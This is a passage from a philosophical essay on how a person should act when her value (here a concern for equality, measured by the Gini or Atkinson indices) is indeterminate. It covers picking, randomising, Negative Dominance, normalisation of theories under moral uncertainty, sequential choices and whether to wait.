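A better reply is that the woman's own preferences about procedures may be enough. She would rather decide when sober than drunk, and she doesn't want to trust a version of herself whom a cult has brainwashed. She can act on these preferences without an idealised self to confirm them. Her judgements about cases allowed any ε from 0.75 to 2, which left open whether to make the transfer when only 40 cents arrive. Suppose her preferences rule out every procedure that would lead her to an ε below 1 or above 1.3. She should then refuse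 that transfer whichever of the remaining values she adopts. When 45 cents arrive, the answer still depends on whether ε is above or below about 1.15, and she may have no preference between the procedures that would settle it.

This reply also answers the objection to idealising that if a person's attitudes determine what is valuable for her, it is hard to see why she should correct them. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, so a flat battery can make the watch wrong. If the watch determined the time, it couldn't be wrong. But the person may simply want to avoid basing her attitudes on ignorance. That gives her a reason to seek information, and the reason doesn't depend on any further standard.

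The drawback is that her actual, limited self decides which idealised selves to trust. This can seem to defeat the purpose of idealising, which was to get guidance from someone wiser. But she can let a wiser self persuade her without giving it the final word. If she learns that after a thousand years of reflection she would care only about the number of paper clips in the world, she can ask what led her there, and reject the result if the only explanation is that her mind had drifted.

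Carlsmith's remaining worry is passivity, where someone treats her true values as already settled by a hypothetical person and sees her own task as finding out what that person would say. He thinks nobody can do this forever, and that we have to create ourselves, often here and now. On his view, she can still be wrong about how to get what she values, and she can decide how much authority to give each procedure. If she has looked at the facts and no procedure she trusts favours 1.1 over 1.2, adopting 1.2 can't be a mistake about what she valued all along.

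## How to act on a value that remains partly undefined

The woman who cares about equality may have to spend money before she has settled how to define it. Suppose the Gini and Atkinson's index with ε = 1 are both still admissible, and she can fund one of four projects. The scores are invented and show how much each project would improve matters by each index:

| Project | Gini | Atkinson |
|---|---|---|
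| a | 10 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 10 |
| c | 6 | 6 |
| d | 5 | 5 |

A cautious rule is to act only where the definitions agree. Both indices rank c above d, so she shouldn't fund d. The indices disagree about every other pair, so the rule leaves her with a, b and c.

A stricter rule permits only what is best on at least one admissible definition, which excludes c as well. J. Robert G. Williams (2014) discusses this rule as Caprice in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*. A defender of the rule can say that c is certainly not the best project, since a beats it by the Gini and b beats it by Atkinson's index. Someone who wants to fund c can answer that no single project beats it by both. Both statements are true, so the dispute is about which matters.

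### Picking and randomising

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in a 1977 article. We choose when we decide for reasons, and we pick when we are strictly indifferent, like a shopper facing a row of identical soup cans. Life would be much harder if we tried to find a reason for taking one can over another.

The woman could pick an index in the same way and fund a or b accordingly. But she is not indifferent between a and b, since raising a's Gini score to 11 wouldn't settle the matter for her. She also gives up 10 points by one of her own definitions, whereas the shopper loses nothing by taking one can rather than another. Williams notes that Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser also considered alternatives that are in some respect incommensurable, which is closer to her case.

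Williams thinks the choice should be truly arbitrary, because someone who always resolved such ties in favour of the Gini would be behaving as if the Gini were correct. Under his Randomize rule, the probability of choosing an option equals the share of admissible definitions that recommend it. If one of two definitions recommends funding a and the other recommends funding b, she has an equal chance of funding either.

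The share is harder to determine when the definitions form a range. If ε can be anything from 0.75 to 2, values below about 1.15 imply that she should refuse the transfer in which 45 cents of each dollar arrive. Those values make up 32 per cent of the range if we spread the values of ε evenly, but 44 per cent if we spread their logarithms evenly. Williams's rule requires a measure over the definitions, and her concern for equality doesn't provide one.

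Picking an option arbitrarily is also different from choosing to randomise. In Williams's example, someone with two equally good cupcakes should just take one. Tossing a coin would be a third option, no better than the other two. For the woman, tossing a coin looks worse. If she tells an assistant to toss a coin between a and b, the average result is 5 by each index, while c gives 6 by each. Both indices therefore rank the coin toss below c on average score, although neither ranks both a and b below c.

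Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, gives a reason to doubt such averages. A consumer might like to have one more apple and one more orange, but have no view about giving up two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges. A coin toss between these trades yields, on average, one more of each fruit, so it seems better than no trade. But the consumer will end up with one of the two trades, and prefers neither to what they have now.

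Lederman turns this thought into an axiom, Negative Dominance: one lottery is preferable to another only if some outcome of the first is preferable to some outcome of the second. Since the woman doesn't prefer c to a or to b, the axiom implies that she doesn't prefer c to a coin toss between a and b either. Lederman proves that when preferences have enough gaps, Negative Dominance conflicts with the standard axiom of Independence, given some other plausible assumptions. Under Independence, the better of two lotteries stays better when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Lederman keeps Negative Dominance and shows that a theory with a weaker form of Independence is consistent. Anyone who rejects the coin toss because of its average scores has to give up Negative Dominance instead.

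*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) uses a related conflict to argue that values are never incomparable. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two villagers gains 4 units of welfare and which loses 2. Each gains 1 on average, so both have better prospects than if nothing happens. The toss is therefore better than doing nothing, by a plausible principle that is a weak form of what economists call ex ante Pareto. But if we can't compare one villager's gain with the other's loss, neither result is better than doing nothing, so the toss isn't better either, by Negative Dominance. Someone who believes in incomparable values has to reject one of these principles, and the paper goes on to ask which. The argument challenges the woman if she thinks her value has gaps that nothing could fill, but it doesn't show her how to fill them.

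### Averaging and the choice of units

If she thinks one of the indices is correct but doesn't know which, she can multiply each score by the probability that its index is correct and add up the results. With equal probabilities, a, b and d average 5 and c averages 6, so she funds c. It still scores highest as long as the Gini's probability is between 0.4 and 0.6. Philosophers who apply this method to moral theories call it maximising expected choiceworthiness.

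Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner torn between giving to a malaria charity and giving to close relatives. The winner assigns probability 0.4 to a theory that scores the charity at 1,000 and the relatives at 10, and 0.6 to one that scores them at 40 and 60. The charity has the higher expected score, 424 to 40. But the units are arbitrary, like those of Oesterheld's utility functions. If we divide the less likely theory's scores by 100, the relatives have the higher expected score, about 36 to 28.

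The woman has the same problem. If we triple all the Atkinson scores, they become 0, 30, 18 and 15. The averages are then 5 for a, 15 for b, 12 for c and 10 for d, so she should fund b. Any multiplier above 1.5 gives the same result. Makins points out that the problem arises even within a single theory. For example, someone may be sure that doctors should give priority to worse-off patients but unsure how much. Uncertainty about ε is very similar.

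One solution is to use a case on which the definitions agree to put them on a common scale, but the result depends heavily on which case we choose. Total utilitarians want the highest total welfare, while average utilitarians want the highest average. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider assuming that the stakes are equal under both theories in worlds with one inhabitant. In a world of billions, the stakes are then enormous for the total view and tiny for the average view, so the total view determines nearly every choice. If we instead assume equal stakes in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, the average view determines nearly every choice.

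Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors propose variance normalisation, which divides each definition's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they are spread around their mean. The standard deviation is 3.56 for the Gini scores and 10.69 for the tripled Atkinson scores. After the division, a, b and d average 1.40 and c averages 1.68. Tripling a scale also triples its standard deviation, so the division cancels the tripling and c wins again.

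Their argument starts from the principle that equally probable theories should have equal influence on what we do. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence. So they measure a theory's influence by the distance from its scores to the nearest set of identical scores, which is its mean score repeated for every option. With n options, the straight-line distance is √n times the standard deviation, so equal influence means equal standard deviations.

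But there are other ways to measure distance. If we add up the absolute differences, we have to equalise the average distance from the median, and if we count only the largest difference, we have to equalise the range between the best and worst scores. Equalising ranges can give odd results. Suppose Sophie gives 99 per cent of her confidence to a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 per cent to a theory that only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. If the two ranges are equal, the gap between a permitted act and a forbidden lie is as large as the whole utilitarian scale. Even at 1 per cent confidence, that gap outweighs the lives of her family, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer at the door to save them.

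A second argument is based on how much a theory gains when we make it very slightly more probable. If we count only how often this changes the decision, we have to equalise the average difference between pairs of options. If we also count how much each change matters according to the theory, we have to equalise the variance. Variance is the only measure that both arguments can support, and Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors tentatively conclude that it is the best.

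Their proofs are formal, but the principle of equal say is not. They defend it as a way to stay neutral between theories and to prevent an improbable theory from determining every decision because the stakes are huge according to that theory. They also discuss the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so if little is at stake according to a theory, we should represent it that way. They disagree about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. If the woman says that neither index should influence her giving more than the other, she is making a substantive judgement. If far more really is at stake in these projects by Atkinson's index, dividing by the standard deviation hides this.

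The result also depends on which options we include. Suppose someone proposes a fifth project, e, with a Gini score of 5 and an Atkinson score of −40. Project e is worse than c on both indices, so she would never fund it. But including it raises the standard deviation of the original Atkinson scores to 18.4, which shrinks the differences between the other projects on that index. Project a now averages 1.57 and c only 1.10.

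Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore prefer to normalise over all the decisions a person might face, weighting each by its probability before she had any evidence. They show that normalising within each decision can also lead someone to choose B over A, C over B and A over C. The wider version is harder to use, since the woman would have to know roughly how both indices score every project she might be offered. They accept this because they want a standard for correct decisions, not a practical method. One of their collaborators writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a LessWrong post, that "in a certain sense, this work failed", and adds that any normalisation that respects unanimity, and doesn't simply let one theory decide, is sensitive to irrelevant options.

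Makins avoids comparing theories by asking how much a person would want each option if a given theory were true. The answers all lie on one scale because they measure the strength of one person's desires. The woman might find that she would want b over a if Atkinson's index were correct just as much as she would want a over b if the Gini were correct. That would be enough to justify the original units and funding c. This method is less helpful if her hypothetical desires are as vague as her definition of equality.

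### Switching between definitions

Picking a definition afresh for each decision can leave a funder with an option that is worse, by every admissible definition, than the one she started with. Suppose she is funding option c. She consults the Gini and moves the money to option a. A year later she consults Atkinson's index and moves it to option d. An admissible definition supports each move, but d is worse than c by both.

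Williams has a similar example. Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter a machine that will change him so much that it is indeterminate whether Omega, the person who comes out, is still Alpha. A broker offers to give Omega a fortune if Alpha pays a small sum now, which Alpha could otherwise spend on a party.

| Alpha's decision | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
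| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Reject the offer | 10 | −90 |
| Invest, then cancel for half the money back | 5 | −95 |

Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to cancel the deal for half the money. Investing and then cancelling leaves Alpha 5 points worse off than rejecting the first offer, whoever Omega is, even though cancelling looks attractive if Omega is someone else. If Alpha decides on each offer by a separate fair coin flip, he does this a quarter of the time.

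The simplest remedy is to commit to one definition. If the woman adopts the Gini permanently, she moves from c to a and stays there. The drawback is that she never again gives any weight to Atkinson's index, even when much more is at stake by that measure, and even though her original choice was arbitrary.

She can also let her past choices gradually narrow the set of definitions. Williams suggests keeping a list of the remaining definitions and crossing off those under which one's latest choice was wrong. When she moves from c to a, she crosses off Atkinson's index, so she has no grounds for moving on to d. If she starts with a range of definitions, each decision removes only some.

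The order of her decisions therefore matters. In one of Williams's examples, a series of 99 colour patches runs from almost clearly red to almost clearly not red, and there are 100 equally good places to put the boundary. Someone who sees the 91st patch on its own has a 9 per cent chance of calling it red. If they have already called the first 90 red, only ten boundaries are left, and the chance rises to 90 per cent. Similarly, if the woman approves a series of increasingly leaky transfers, she will probably approve one that she would have refused had she seen it first. An arbitrary decision about ten dollars could then constrain how she later gives away ten million.

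Moss, in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, criticises Williams's theory and denies that rationality includes basic requirements that link one time to another. On this view, what the woman should do today can't depend on last year's whim as such. Williams can reply that the list is a practical way to avoid a real loss. That seems a good enough reason to keep a list, but not to obey it when the stakes have become much larger.

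Another remedy is to plan the whole sequence in advance. The sequence from c to a to d ends in d, so she should stay with c according to both indices. But she would need a plan for every offer she might receive. Ten yes-or-no decisions allow 1,024 sequences, not counting the chance events on which later offers may depend. Williams says adopting such a complete plan is no more in his power than hitting a bullseye from twenty metres.

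Planners normally save work by solving the last decision first and working backwards. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, explains that this shortcut doesn't work for people who depart from expected utility and evaluate whole plans. Jaffray proposes treating a person's successive selves as cooperating partners, and describes ways to do this that avoid losses from conflict between those selves and are still feasible to compute.

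She could instead change projects only when the new one is better by every admissible definition. She would then move from d to c and stay there, and no series of such moves could leave her worse off by both indices. She needs neither a record nor a plan to follow this rule. But if she starts with a, she stays with a, so where she ends up depends heavily on where she starts. Lederman mentions that economists have used incomplete preferences to explain why people hold on to what they have.

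### Matching the method to the tie

Hedging by probability suits someone who doesn't know a fact. In Williams (2013), a preprint of the same article, Alpha first faces a machine with a known 50 per cent chance of killing him and producing someone else. Investing is worth 0 on average and rejecting the offer is worth −40, so he should invest. With the indeterminate machine, the scores are the same, but there is no hidden fact about whether Omega is Alpha to assign a probability to, and Williams says that we have "no recipe for aggregating" the scores.

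If the woman's concern for equality is indeterminate in this way, the calculation that selected c has no basis. She could weight each side by its share of the definitions, but that share depends on how she spreads the values of ε and would not be the probability of anything. She can still reject d. Williams would have her pick a or b because, however she makes her concern precise, one of them is better than c.

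Someone who dreads doing nothing for equality by one of her own definitions will find this opposition to compromise hard to accept. She can fund c for that reason, but her dread is a further attitude that the indeterminacy doesn't require. The philosopher Isaac Levi allowed for caution by first selecting the acts that are best on some admissible view, then choosing the one among them whose worst score is highest. This rule excludes c at the first step and leaves a and b tied with a worst score of 0.

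If her value is incomplete, she has no reason to pick a definition. She cares about what the indices agree on, so she may fund a, b or c, and averaging the indices would add a ranking that her value doesn't contain. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, would resist treating the two cases so differently, since he argues that choosing between conflicting values is a form of choosing under indeterminacy. If the definition is still hers to choose, it is natural for her to commit to one.

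Philosophers have not agreed on a rule for acting under indeterminacy. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams (2017) compares three kinds of theory about what to do when it is indeterminate what one morally ought to do, and picks out the best version of each. Bales (2017) asks whether an act is worth choosing when its permissibility is indeterminate. He presents a counterexample to two existing answers and offers two new ones.

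### Whether to wait

A grant to build a dam is hard to undo, so the woman may want to wait until she has a clearer definition. She has less reason to wait if a project is easy to stop, because she can fund c for a year and then reconsider.

Adam Elga showed that Williams's theory can forbid waiting even when the delay itself does no harm. Suppose she can put off the decision for a month, which keeps every option open and gains a point by both indices from the interest. If she knows that she will then pick a or b at random, waiting is worth 6 on average by each index. But a is worth 10 now by the Gini, and b is worth 10 now by Atkinson's index. Waiting is therefore not best by either index, so the stricter rule forbids it. The cautious rule permits it, since neither a nor b beats waiting by both indices.

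Williams's first reply is that she can decide now what to do later. Waiting and then funding *a* is worth 11 by the Gini and 1 by Atkinson's index, which is more than funding *a* today is worth by either measure. He concedes that this doesn't cover every case, because the later decision may depend on events that nobody would think to plan for.

How long she should wait depends on what she could learn. Suppose one index is correct but she doesn't know which, each is equally likely, and their scores are comparable. Funding c today is worth 6 points. If studying the question were certain to reveal the correct index, she could then fund the best project and get 10, so she should accept a delay that loses up to 4 points. If the study had only a one in four chance of revealing it, she should accept a loss of up to 1 point.

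If her concern is indeterminate, the study cannot find the correct index, because there isn't one. She might still come to care about something more definite, but she could also make that decision today. While she waits, the families who need the money are getting poorer. If every project loses 10 per cent of its value each year, funding c after two years achieves 4.86 by each index, less than the 5 she could get by funding d now.
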